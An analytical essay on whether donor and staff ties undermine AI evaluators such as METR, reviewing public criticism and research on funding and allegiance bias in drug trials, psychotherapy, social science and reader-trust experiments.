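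Bass's claim that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" appeared on 14 September. Two days later, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) made a much better argument in an equally angry tone. Gyges starts with METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees also work. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also doubts that an organisation of about 35 people, few of whom work directly on evaluations, could keep track of a company that employs thousands. And unlike a bank with its supervisor, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

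Gyges also objects to METR's free tokens, and adds a claim that Bass did not make. According to Gyges, METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had paid for. If so, this is the missing link between METR and Moskovitz's fortune, and the sum exceeds METR's total spending in 2024. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving gave RAND the money on the understanding that METR would receive it, but admits having no proof. RAND and METR could clear this up by publishing the terms. Even without such an understanding, METR would have a reason to care about the opinion of a donor that also funds policy work.

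Most of Gyges's case would still apply if all of METR's donors changed, however, because METR would still have too few people and no legal powers. METR had conceded the point about powers in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. It said that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight, and it called its early work on GPT-4 and Claude informal pilots. The complaint about the bank comparison therefore applies more to Amodei, though Gyges also blames METR for not correcting Amodei.

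The political press covered the donors on 17 September, when the Washington Examiner published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), which reported that Anthropic's allies had backed groups warning about AI. If "allies" includes investors such as Moskovitz and Tallinn, the grants are real, but the term is loose, given Moskovitz's public worries about Anthropic. An investor's gift does not commit a non-profit to what the company wants.

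The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) described a loop in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety organisations publicise alarming incidents, donors subsidise journalists to cover them, and public fear then gives evaluators more power. The foundation, which campaigns against online censorship, also criticised METR for its chief executive's past support for open borders and for its work with RAND, which gets more than half of its money from the federal government. In 2023, RAND was criticised for taking a billionaire's money. METR and its partners would probably struggle to find donors who satisfied both sets of critics.

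A 2026 report by the Bull Moose Project, a political group, gave larger figures for a network of donors centred on Coefficient Giving. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post that called the New York Post's account of the report deceptive, quotes the figures as $5.9 billion spent by the network and more than $611 million given to candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations. The first figure probably includes a lot of giving unrelated to AI, since Coefficient Giving also funds global health and animal welfare. The second combines election spending with research funding, so it doesn't show how much any evaluator received.

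Government officials meanwhile attacked effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good and whose supporters include many AI safety researchers and donors. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a political adviser to Trump from outside the White House wrote a memo that circulated there. The memo blamed the movement for building an "AI-doom pipeline" and named Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, among the people who built its network. Amodei has denied being a member, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has said she does not identify with the term. Neither article reports these officials disputing an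 evaluator's findings.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes the closest thing to official distrust of evaluators. It reports that some White House officials and AI executives saw the existing groups as too closely tied to the top AI companies. Critics had singled out people at METR, which investigated the Hugging Face breach, for their closeness to effective altruism and to the companies they would be checking. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who then joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, and an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR.

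METR replied that it takes no money from the leading AI companies, and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. The second answer is useful, but an outsider would also want to know when OpenAI first approached him. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community had always been small and that people from the leading companies were well suited to judge what models can do. According to Curi, the officials themselves complained about closeness to AI companies. The criticism of METR's ties to effective altruism is more relevant to donors, since some of them support the movement, but Curi does not mention anyone objecting to a donor's policy campaign.

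### Bak-Coleman's map and the charge of guilt by association

The most systematic criticism so far is *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), by the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, had published an open letter calling on AI companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators, and Bak-Coleman asked whether the Forum's own members would qualify. He drew an interactive map of the ties between AI companies, donors associated with effective altruism and the evaluators. He concluded that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three.

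One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who runs an evaluator called Guidelight. Hedley was previously a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, a fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a programme director at Longview Philanthropy, and he co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. Bak-Coleman also points to Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was a founding adviser to another evaluator, Transluce. Bak-Coleman makes a few exceptions among the Forum's members, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

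Bak-Coleman takes his standard from METR's conflict-of-interest policy: whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust" in an assessment after reading the full details of a conflict. He asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, the charity was "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluators were "Cleaner Futures". He expects the objection that the donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles or that former employees have sold theirs, and replies that he is concerned more with the structure and how it looks than with anyone's intentions.

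The analogy works well for donors who own AI shares, but less well for donors who want AI companies held back, since oil investors do not usually fund campaigns to license oil companies. METR's standard is also about what people would actually think, which Bak-Coleman had not measured. He invites readers to share his reaction, and many probably will, but he cannot tell how much less they would trust a particular report, or whether they would trust it less than the company's own tests.

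A map of connections also makes it hard to tell serious ties from trivial ones. Hedley's old job at Longview is a fairly ordinary item on a CV. But Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. For judging evaluators' independence, those donations deserve far more attention than past jobs.

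People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to its independence standard, AEF-1. He was not reassured and criticised the standard's gaps in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

Defenders of evaluators object more generally that this kind of argument is guilt by association. They note that financial regulators also hire from the industry they regulate, because few other people understand it, and that former housemates and colleagues often disagree. They say critics should therefore name a decision that an evaluator got wrong. The critics answer that ties make bias more likely even when they do not prove it, and that outsiders can learn of a marriage long before they can learn what an evaluator left out of a report.

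Critics are right to treat an evaluator's ties as evidence of possible bias. Such ties justify demanding disclosure and recusal, particularly when the evaluator works from confidential material that readers cannot check. They are a poor reason to reject a finding, though, because they do not show which way it would be wrong. The Foundation for Freedom Online thinks evaluators help to spread alarm, while some campaigners for strict regulation think the same evaluators are too gentle, since they depend on AI companies for access, avoid talking about extinction and give the companies good publicity.

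### What damage can anyone show?

No evaluator is known to have lost a contract because of its donors. The closest case is RAND's possible grant from NIST, but the public record does not show how much NIST had planned to pay or whether it changed its mind. There is also no documented case of an official rejecting an evaluator's finding because a donor also funded advocacy. Curi reports that White House officials had doubts about evaluators as a group, which could matter a great deal when the government decides whom to rely on, but she does not report how many officials had these doubts or any decision that followed.

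Companies have kept using METR. A month after the attacks, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The team has six members, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This shows that METR did not lose the job over the dispute, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks METR is too friendly to Anthropic, since Anthropic would be happy to hire a friendly evaluator. METR's contract with the European AI Office is better evidence of its credibility, because that office regulates AI companies and has no obvious reason to prefer an evaluator who is friendly to them, although METR may have won the contract before the attacks.

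Anthropic has also brought in Accenture, a large consulting firm. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic would pay Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, while saying that pooled or government money would be better. Some of this work might have gone to METR if it had been less controversial, but there is no evidence of that, and METR would have needed many more staff to do it. If distrust of donors does push work towards consulting firms, the result could be worse, because the company being evaluated would pay the evaluator directly.

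No published poll seems to have asked whether people trust AI evaluators, or whether learning about the donors changes their answer, although researchers have run experiments of that kind on other sorts of research. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans said that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and notes that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the administration began its campaign. The attacks on effective altruism therefore do not seem to have calmed people, but the poll was about AI, and someone can fear AI and still distrust METR.

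The lack of recorded damage is only mildly reassuring. An official who distrusts an evaluator can simply not contact it, and companies do not publish which evaluators they turned down. There has also been less than three months to see any consequences of the autumn attacks on METR, compared with almost two years for FrontierMath.

Six AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The selection of those auditors will be a better test of whether funding disputes damage evaluators' credibility. If the companies or the White House pass over an evaluator and give its donors as the reason, that will be the first documented case of such damage.

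## Does the source of money change what researchers find?

None of the critics in these disputes showed that a donor had changed an AI evaluator's findings. Researchers in medicine and social science have spent decades looking for a funding effect in their own fields, meaning a statistical link between who pays for research and what it concludes. The evidence is strongest where a company pays for studies of its own product. A donor with a policy aim has more in common with researchers who want a particular answer because of their beliefs, and the evidence that such beliefs bias findings is weaker and more disputed.

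### Companies that study their own products

In 2017 Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that had each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. They wrote the review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. In the review, sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

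If 50 out of every 100 independent studies find that a drug works, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64 out of every 100 sponsored studies would. That is a serious bias if doctors rely on the studies, but sponsors would still not get the answer they want in about 36 of the 100. Side effects are the closest thing in a drug trial to what an AI safety evaluator looks for, but only four papers in the review covered them, and the estimate was too imprecise to show whether sponsorship made any difference.

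Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies were run about as well as independent ones. The two groups did similarly on random allocation of patients, follow-up and reporting all the outcomes they had measured. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. Lisa Bero, one of the review's authors, told Medical Xpress (2017) that there was "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases".

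These checks miss the bias because they test whether a trial was run properly, and researchers can properly run a trial designed around a question that suits the sponsor. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. None of those trials could have shown that a competitor's drug was better. The article also describes a study of projects sponsored by the food industry, in which 40 per cent looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and only 10 per cent looked at highly processed food. The write-up can be slanted too. Lundh and colleagues found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in independent ones.

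The Cochrane comparison doesn't rule out that companies may simply pay for trials of better drugs. To address this, Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, looked at psychiatric trials that compared the same drugs but had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth, which launched the antidepressant Effexor in 1993, paid for trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding.

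Across all the trials, a drug looked 49 per cent more effective when its manufacturer was involved than when it was tested against the same competitors without the manufacturer's involvement. Differences in dose, length of trial and type of patient explained little of this gap. Selective publication explained most of it, because sponsors' trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well. A company's published trials can therefore be misleading as a whole even if each one is honest. When Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data, the gap shrank. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, although Oostrom notes that other norms were changing at the same time.

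The gap can be much larger when researchers have more room for judgement. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that authors with tobacco industry ties were 88 times more likely than others to conclude that passive smoking was not harmful. This must be an odds ratio, because a probability 88 times higher would be possible only if nearly all the other reviews had found harm. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 10 out of 100 unaffiliated reviews found no harm, an odds ratio of 88 would mean that about 91 out of 100 affiliated reviews did, or about nine times as many.

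Very few of these reviews used a systematic method, so their authors could largely decide which studies to include and how much to trust each one. Three-quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding. The study cannot show how many authors the industry persuaded and how many it sought out because they already doubted the danger.

### Researchers with a cause

A donor such as Margit Doyle has no product to defend, though she does own Norwell shares. Her licensing campaign might still lead to distortion "in the service of what may be perceived to be righteous ends", as *White hat bias* (Cope and Allison, 2010) describes it.

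Cope and Allison looked at two studies of sugary drinks and body weight. Each study had some statistically significant results and some that were not, so later writers could choose which to mention. Lusk quotes their figures in *Do Scientists Mislead?*. Of the papers that cited the first study, 84.3 per cent overstated the evidence against sugary drinks and four papers (3.5 per cent) understated it, which implies a sample of about 114. For the second study, 66.7 per cent overstated the evidence and none understated it. Cope and Allison found a similar pattern in papers on whether breastfeeding protects against obesity.

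The errors mostly ran in one direction, but Cope and Allison did not measure anyone's motives and offered righteous zeal only as a conjecture. Scientists may simply prefer to cite positive results. Catalog of Bias' *White hat bias* reports an analysis of 437 articles that cited a trial of remdesivir, a treatment for COVID-19. Of these, 55.8 per cent mentioned only benefits and 6.4 per cent only harms. Hope during a pandemic could explain that imbalance as well as any moral cause could, and here the error favoured a company's product. Both analyses also concern how scientists describe other people's findings, so they are better evidence about what a campaign might do with an evaluator's report than about what the evaluator would write.

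Some researchers think that talk of white hat bias distracts from money. *Are All Conflicts Alike?* raises the possibility that treating beliefs like financial ties makes the financial ties seem normal. It also compares 133 articles about sugary drinks, published as the field moved from uncertainty to a consensus that the drinks cause harm. Of the independent articles, 82 per cent found at least some evidence of harm, compared with 7 per cent of those with industry ties. If the consensus is right, the industry-linked articles were much further from the truth. However, the comparison uses the consensus as its standard of accuracy, so it would miss any white hat bias that helped create the consensus.

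### Therapists who test their own therapies

Psychotherapy offers better evidence on belief, because researchers often have a favourite therapy, a preference psychologists call researcher allegiance, and readers can usually tell from the paper which one it is. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 meta-analyses, each of which had pooled many studies. The average correlation between allegiance and outcome was 0.26, a moderate effect, so allegiance accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in results. The correlation also varied with whether the people who did the meta-analysis believed in allegiance bias, so research on bias can evidently be biased too.

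The main objection is that researchers may prefer a therapy because earlier trials showed that it works, in which case it would do well in later trials without any bias. To test this, Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, looked only at versions of trauma-focused therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, which they took to be equally effective. If the objection were right, allegiance should not have predicted the results. In 29 comparisons from 20 studies, it explained 12 per cent of the variation. This is fairly good evidence of bias, although it relies on the therapies being equally effective.

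*A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) compared 240 trials from 30 meta-analyses. Trials run by a therapy's supporters gave odds ratios 1.31 times as large as those from other trials (1.03 to 1.66). At that ratio, a therapy that doubled the odds of recovery in trials by neutral researchers would multiply them by about 2.6 in trials by its supporters. But in 12 of the 30 meta-analyses, supporters got worse results than other researchers, and there was no clear difference for cognitive behavioural therapy, the most common type in the sample.

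Two subgroup results are useful for thinking about AI. The ratio rose to 2.39 when the same person had invented the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists, so bias may be greatest where one person controls several steps. The effect disappeared in trials that checked whether therapists had delivered the treatment as intended. Neither result is secure, because the subgroups are small and one contains only six meta-analyses.

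Dragioti and colleagues, like Lundh and colleagues, found no significant link between the bias and a study's overall quality. But an earlier meta-analysis of 79 comparisons by Munder's group found that allegiance mattered more in weaker studies, according to *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research*. One explanation is that enthusiasts put less effort into the therapy they hope to beat. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* describes trials that prevent this by having each therapy's supporters plan and supervise their own side of the comparison.

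### One dataset, 71 teams and a dispute about immigration

Psychotherapists collect new data for each trial, but many of the choices in an AI evaluation come after the data exist. A large social science experiment was well suited to studying such choices because it gave 158 researchers in 71 teams the same survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Before they began, the researchers said whether they wanted immigration laws tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, which ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

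Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed these estimates and found that teams that favoured immigration tended to conclude that it increased support for welfare, while teams that opposed it tended to conclude the reverse. After adjusting for the researchers' disciplines and experience, the gap between the two groups was equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all estimates. Five choices of method, such as whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by yearly arrivals, accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. Each option was defensible, and no single choice mattered much, but certain combinations did. Other researchers, who saw descriptions of the methods but not the results, rated the methods of teams with strong views on either side lower than those of moderate teams.

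Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reject this conclusion. They say that a coding error effectively removed 80 estimates, from four teams, that contradicted the hypothesis, and that the link is no longer statistically significant once those estimates are restored. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains how this could happen. Each of the four teams was alone in its category of academic discipline, so a model that compares teams within disciplines had nothing to compare it with. Auspurg and Brüderl also tried 84 versions of the analysis, and the link was significant only in Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two closely related ones.

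In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau replied that there was no coding error and that their conclusions stand. In their original paper's own robustness test, the link was significant by a fairly lenient standard in 88 per cent of 883 versions. The two sides disagree about which versions are reasonable, and counting versions cannot settle that.

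The study is weak evidence that ideology drove the results. Only nine teams opposed immigration, and the two camps' unadjusted averages were close. The direction of any bias is also less obvious than it seems. As a reader of the critical post pointed out, some libertarians support immigration because they hope it will reduce support for welfare. But neither side disputes that competent teams with the same data and question got very different answers. That left plenty of room for bias, whether or not politics affected these results.

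Two older experiments that Borjas and Breznau describe have fewer problems of this kind, because the experimenters assigned the conclusions at random. In one, psychologists reviewed a manuscript about student activists that came in two versions, which differed only in whether the activists had better or worse wellbeing than other students. Left-leaning reviewers rated the version more favourable to activists significantly higher. In the other, Norwegian researchers judged the design of an invented study better when its conclusion suited left-liberal views. So beliefs can affect how experts judge a method. An evaluator's staff make the same kind of judgement when they decide whether a surprising test result is real or a fault in the test.

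### Did the money change the finding, or find the researcher?

Suppose the two teams Doyle funded report greater danger from AI than the three she turned down. She may have chosen people who already expected danger (selection), or her money may have changed what they concluded (influence). The difference matters because a firewall can prevent influence but not selection.

Comparing results by funder, as the Cochrane review did, cannot separate the two. Oostrom's method removes one kind of selection by comparing only trials that test the same drugs. She found that companies did favour better drugs and weaker competitors, and that a gap remained after she accounted for this. But her method doesn't rule out selection of researchers, because a company can still choose whom to fund.

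The immigration experiment nearly isolates the effect of researchers' beliefs, because the organisers assigned the question and the data, and no donor had a stake in the answer. Any real link between politics and results in that experiment would show how much a donor could influence findings by choosing which researchers to fund, without ever speaking to them. The psychotherapy studies are similar, except that some researchers also have careers or income tied to the therapy they invented.

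To isolate the influence of money, one would have to change the funding and keep the researchers the same. Comparing a team's work before and after a grant helps, but donors may pick teams whose views are already moving toward theirs. A lottery would be better. If Doyle judged ten teams equally good and drew lots for five grants, any later difference between winners and losers that was too large to be chance would have to come from the money. It could still reflect harmless effects, such as being able to afford more tests. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat came closest to this kind of test by randomly changing how auditors were chosen and paid.

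None of the studies of belief varied the source of a philanthropic grant, so they are stronger evidence that donors with a policy aim can affect findings by choosing researchers than by influencing them. Researchers who want a particular answer seem somewhat more likely to get it, at least in psychotherapy, and a donor can choose such researchers. It is unclear whether a donor's hopes also change the conclusions of researchers who began without a view. The drug trials suggest that this is possible, but a company with a product to sell has more at stake than most donors, and often more control over publication.

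### Where AI evaluators have to use judgement

An AI evaluation offers at least as many choices as the immigration data did, starting with which tasks to set. Suppose Hollin wants to know whether Norwell's new agent can break into computer networks. The agent might succeed on 8 out of 10 small practice networks with known flaws, and on 1 out of 10 networks with good defences and staff who respond to attacks. Both tests are legitimate, and a careful report would describe the networks, but most people will only hear "80 per cent" or "10 per cent".

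Next, Hollin has to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out the model's abilities. It can give the agent better tools, rewrite the instructions or allow more attempts. If an agent has a 10 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The 65 per cent figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying, and the 10 per cent figure if the system would raise the alarm after the first failure. A difference in computing power was one likely reason OpenAI and Epoch AI got such different scores for o3 on FrontierMath.

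Elicitation also has no natural end, which makes it particularly open to bias. Borjas and Breznau suggest that beliefs could affect results innocently, because research takes effort and people stop looking once they have a result that makes sense to them. A Hollin researcher who expects the agent to be dangerous may decide after a failed attack that the instructions need more work, and spend another three weeks on them, while a colleague who expects it to be harmless may accept the failure and write it up. Both would be acting in good faith, and they might not report how long they had tried.

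Scoring is easy when a computer can check the answer, but much harder when a person has to decide whether an agent deceived someone or misunderstood an instruction. Hollin's two possible rates of misbehaviour, 15 and 7.5 per cent, came from such a judgement. Hollin could hide the developer's name from scorers, much as a drug trial hides which pill a patient took. That would help with favouritism between companies, but not with a scorer who thinks all AI agents are deceptive.

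Extrapolation allows the widest range of answers, because small differences grow over time. Suppose the best agents can now complete tasks that take a person 8 hours, and Hollin wants to predict when they will complete tasks that take a month of work, or 160 hours. That requires a little over four doublings. If task length doubles every four months, agents will get there in about 17 months, and if it doubles every six months, in about 26. The rate Hollin gets may depend on whether it fits the trend to the past year or the past five years. A legislator deciding whether a licensing law can wait until the next session might well vote differently on the two forecasts.

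These choices can also compound. If four of them each raised an estimate of danger by a fifth, the estimate would roughly double, but a reviewer who checked them one at a time might not object to any.

Doyle's campaign and Norwell may want the same testing choices. Norwell would like its agent to look capable at ordinary programming and incapable of hacking, but the two skills overlap a lot. More elicitation gives the company a better score to advertise and the campaign a more frightening one, so both could be happy with a test that uses more of it.

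### Comparing AI results by funder

The ICML paper that traced 519 evaluations to their funders did not compare the findings, and neither did Bak-Coleman's map of ties between donors and evaluators, so they don't show whether evaluators with different funders reach different conclusions about the same AI system. Any estimate of the effect has to come from other fields, where it ranges from undetectable to very large, as in the reviews of passive smoking.

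The existing evaluations might be too few to detect a modest effect. Suppose half of the evaluations with one kind of funder find a serious problem, and evaluations with the other kind are 1.27 times as likely to find one, the same ratio as in the drug studies. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 200 evaluations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The ICML paper includes only about 166 evaluations by outsiders, and the effective number is smaller because some organisations produced more than one.

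There might be just enough data to compare the outsiders' tests with the roughly 350 that companies ran themselves. The comparison would be useful because the best evidence of a funding effect concerns companies that test their own products. Anyone who discounts Hollin's findings because of Doyle's campaign has better grounds for discounting Norwell's tests of its own model. But the two sets of tests would differ in more than funding. Companies and outsiders often test for different things, and a company decides which outside evaluations to include in its system card. If companies left out unflattering ones, outsiders would look more lenient than they are.

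A smaller study could avoid most of these problems by copying the immigration experiment. Its organisers would ask a dozen teams with different funders how dangerous they expected an agent to be, then give them all the same records of that agent and have each team estimate how often it misbehaved. This would cover scoring and interpretation. To cover elicitation as well, each team would need its own access to the model and the same computing budget, which an AI company would have to agree to provide.

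## Do readers trust a finding less when they learn who paid for it?

Drug companies' studies of their own drugs favour the sponsor often enough that readers have good reason to trust them less. In experiments, readers sometimes do trust such findings less and sometimes ignore the funder. Nearly all of these experiments tested reactions to companies, so the evidence on donors with a cause comes from the few that included charities or campaigning groups.

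### How doctors react to a drug company's money

In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American physicians summaries of invented trials of invented drugs. Each summary named a large drug company as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the US government's medical research agency), or named no funder. The researchers also varied the quality of the trials' methods across three levels. Each physician read three summaries, which together covered all three funding conditions and all three quality levels.

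The odds that a physician would be willing to prescribe the drug were 0.68 times as high with company funding as with no named funder, and 0.52 times as high as with NIH funding. An odds ratio of 0.52 means that if 50 out of 100 physicians would prescribe the drug after reading the NIH version, about 34 would after reading the company version. Rigour had a larger effect than funding, with a highly rigorous trial roughly tripling the odds compared with a moderately rigorous one. But physicians gave company trials less credence at every level of rigour, including the highest. According to NEJM Clinician, the lead author in the company version also had a financial tie, so the difference may not be due to funding alone.

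The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* argues that this reaction could be rational. A reader cannot tell from a summary whether a company held back data or left other trials unpublished. If companies do this more than other funders, their trials deserve less trust, but it is unclear how much less, and the physicians had no way to work it out.

Two European experiments found no such loss of trust. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, took 75 real summaries of company-funded trials and made three versions of each. The first left out the funding, the second named the company, and the third also listed the authors' ties to it. Each of 354 French general practitioners read one version of one summary and rated their confidence in its conclusions from 0 to 10. Confidence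 was 0.2 points higher for the second version than for the first, and 0.4 points lower for the third, but both differences could easily be due to chance. But the experiment was designed to detect only a large effect, and its results are compatible with a loss of up to 1.3 points for the third version.

In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) had 395 Dutch psychiatrists rate the credibility of a summary about an invented antipsychotic. The average rating was 4.64 out of 10 when the summary disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it did not, which is no clear difference. The reported result had a larger effect. Psychiatrists rated the summary 0.81 points higher when the new drug was no better than an existing one, perhaps because they knew that journals publish too many positive results.

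The American physicians in Kesselheim's study may have reacted more strongly because each saw three summaries with different funders, which drew attention to the difference. The French and Dutch doctors each read one summary, as someone looking up a treatment might. People who learn about METR's donors from a critical article are more like the American physicians, because the article is about the money. A legislator's assistant who skips a line about funding in a long technical report is more like the Dutch psychiatrists.

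People's stated views about funding are also a poor guide to how they react to it. The Dutch psychiatrists rated their agreement that a drug company can influence study results at an average of 8.0 out of 10, but those who agreed most strongly were no harder on the company-funded summary. Surveys of the general public probably have the same weakness. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 58 per cent of Americans said they would trust research less if an industry had funded it, while about half said government funding would make no difference. Many of those who said industry funding would lower their trust might not notice it in a real report.

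### Companies, charities and campaigners

Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, compared several kinds of organisation. They told 526 American adults about a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fats in food are harmful. The study's partners were one or more of Kellogg's, Purdue University, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, a government agency) and the Union of Concerned Scientists, which the researchers described only as "a non-governmental organization". Each participant read about one of the 15 possible combinations, then rated from 1 to 7 how fair they expected the research to be, answering questions such as whether the partners would hide important findings.

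Including Kellogg's lowered the fairness rating by 0.92 points, and including the Union of Concerned Scientists raised it by 0.41. Purdue and the CDC made no clear difference. In a second experiment, with 627 people and a study of genetically modified grain, Kellogg's lowered the rating by 0.73 points and the Union of Concerned Scientists raised it by 0.27. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which replaced the CDC, again made no clear difference. Only Kellogg's made people more suspicious, and adding respectable partners did not fully offset its effect. With all four partners, the trans fats study scored 4.56, against 5.42 with the Union of Concerned Scientists alone.

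In a third experiment, 222 people described the partnership's strengths and weaknesses in their own words. Of those whose partnership included Kellogg's, 77 per cent made a negative comment, compared with 28 per cent of the others. Many wrote that the company would skew the results to protect its profits. When Kellogg's was not involved, a quarter said they saw little or no conflict of interest, while 17 per cent still worried about one. One of them suspected that the government and universities might have an "agenda".

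The Union of Concerned Scientists campaigns on public policy, yet its involvement made the research seem fairer, which is encouraging for evaluators with donors like Margit Doyle. However, the description did not mention any campaigning, and the researchers had chosen the organisation partly because people in an earlier test liked it better than similar groups. Participants may have thought of it simply as scientists with no product to sell.

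Government officials seem much warier of groups with a known position. In Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, Doberstein describes an experiment he ran on policy staff in British Columbia, Canada. The staff rated the credibility of extracts from studies of the minimum wage and of income splitting, a tax policy. For half of the staff, Doberstein randomly switched the authors' names and left the text alone.

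One extract came from the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank. When Doberstein attributed it to academics at the University of Toronto, the odds of a higher credibility rating rose by nearly 300 per cent. If 20 out of 100 officials would have called the extract credible under its real name, about 50 would have called it credible under the university's. When he attributed an extract by Toronto economists to a left-leaning think tank, the odds of a higher rating fell by 68 per cent. If 80 out of 100 officials would have found the original credible, only about 56 would have found it credible under the think tank's name.

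Officials trusted research from academics most, think tanks less, and research-based advocacy groups least. *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017) reports a larger repeat of the experiment, which Doberstein says confirmed the pattern in three more provinces. He thinks the officials were sensible to consider the source but may have relied on it too heavily and given academics "a free pass".

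These officials knew the organisations by name and could often guess what each would conclude, while Besley's participants learned almost nothing about the Union of Concerned Scientists. That difference could explain why a campaigning group helped in one experiment and hurt in the other. If so, a shared funder would do the most damage among policy professionals, who know which campaigns the donor supports and whose trust an evaluator may need most. The damage should still be smaller than in Doberstein's experiment, because he changed the author of the work, whereas Hollin would still write its own reports and Doyle would appear only as a donor.

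### Can safeguards win the trust back?

Besley, Zahry and colleagues (2019), in *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence*, ran two more experiments on the trans fats study to find out whether safeguards make people trust it more. They told every participant that critics had complained about conflicts of interest in earlier trans fats research. Some participants then read about one or more of these safeguards:

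- **An arm's-length contract:** the university scientists would have sole control of the design, interpretation and publication of the study.
- **An advisory board:** members from government, industry, non-governmental organisations and other universities would give guidance on the same decisions.
- **Open data:** the researchers would release all their data and analyses at the end.

The table gives the average fairness ratings, from 1 to 7, for partnerships with at most one safeguard. The first experiment had 1,263 participants and the second had 1,076, spread over more conditions than the table includes.

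| Safeguard | Purdue and Kellogg's, first experiment | Purdue and Kellogg's, second experiment | Purdue and Union of Concerned Scientists, first experiment | Purdue and Union of Concerned Scientists, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.35 | 4.45 | 5.70 | 5.81 |
| Arm's-length contract | 4.78 | 4.88 | 5.86 | 5.51 |
| Advisory board | 4.68 | 4.61 | 5.57 | 5.91 |
| Open data | 4.68 | 5.17 | 5.47 | 5.68 |

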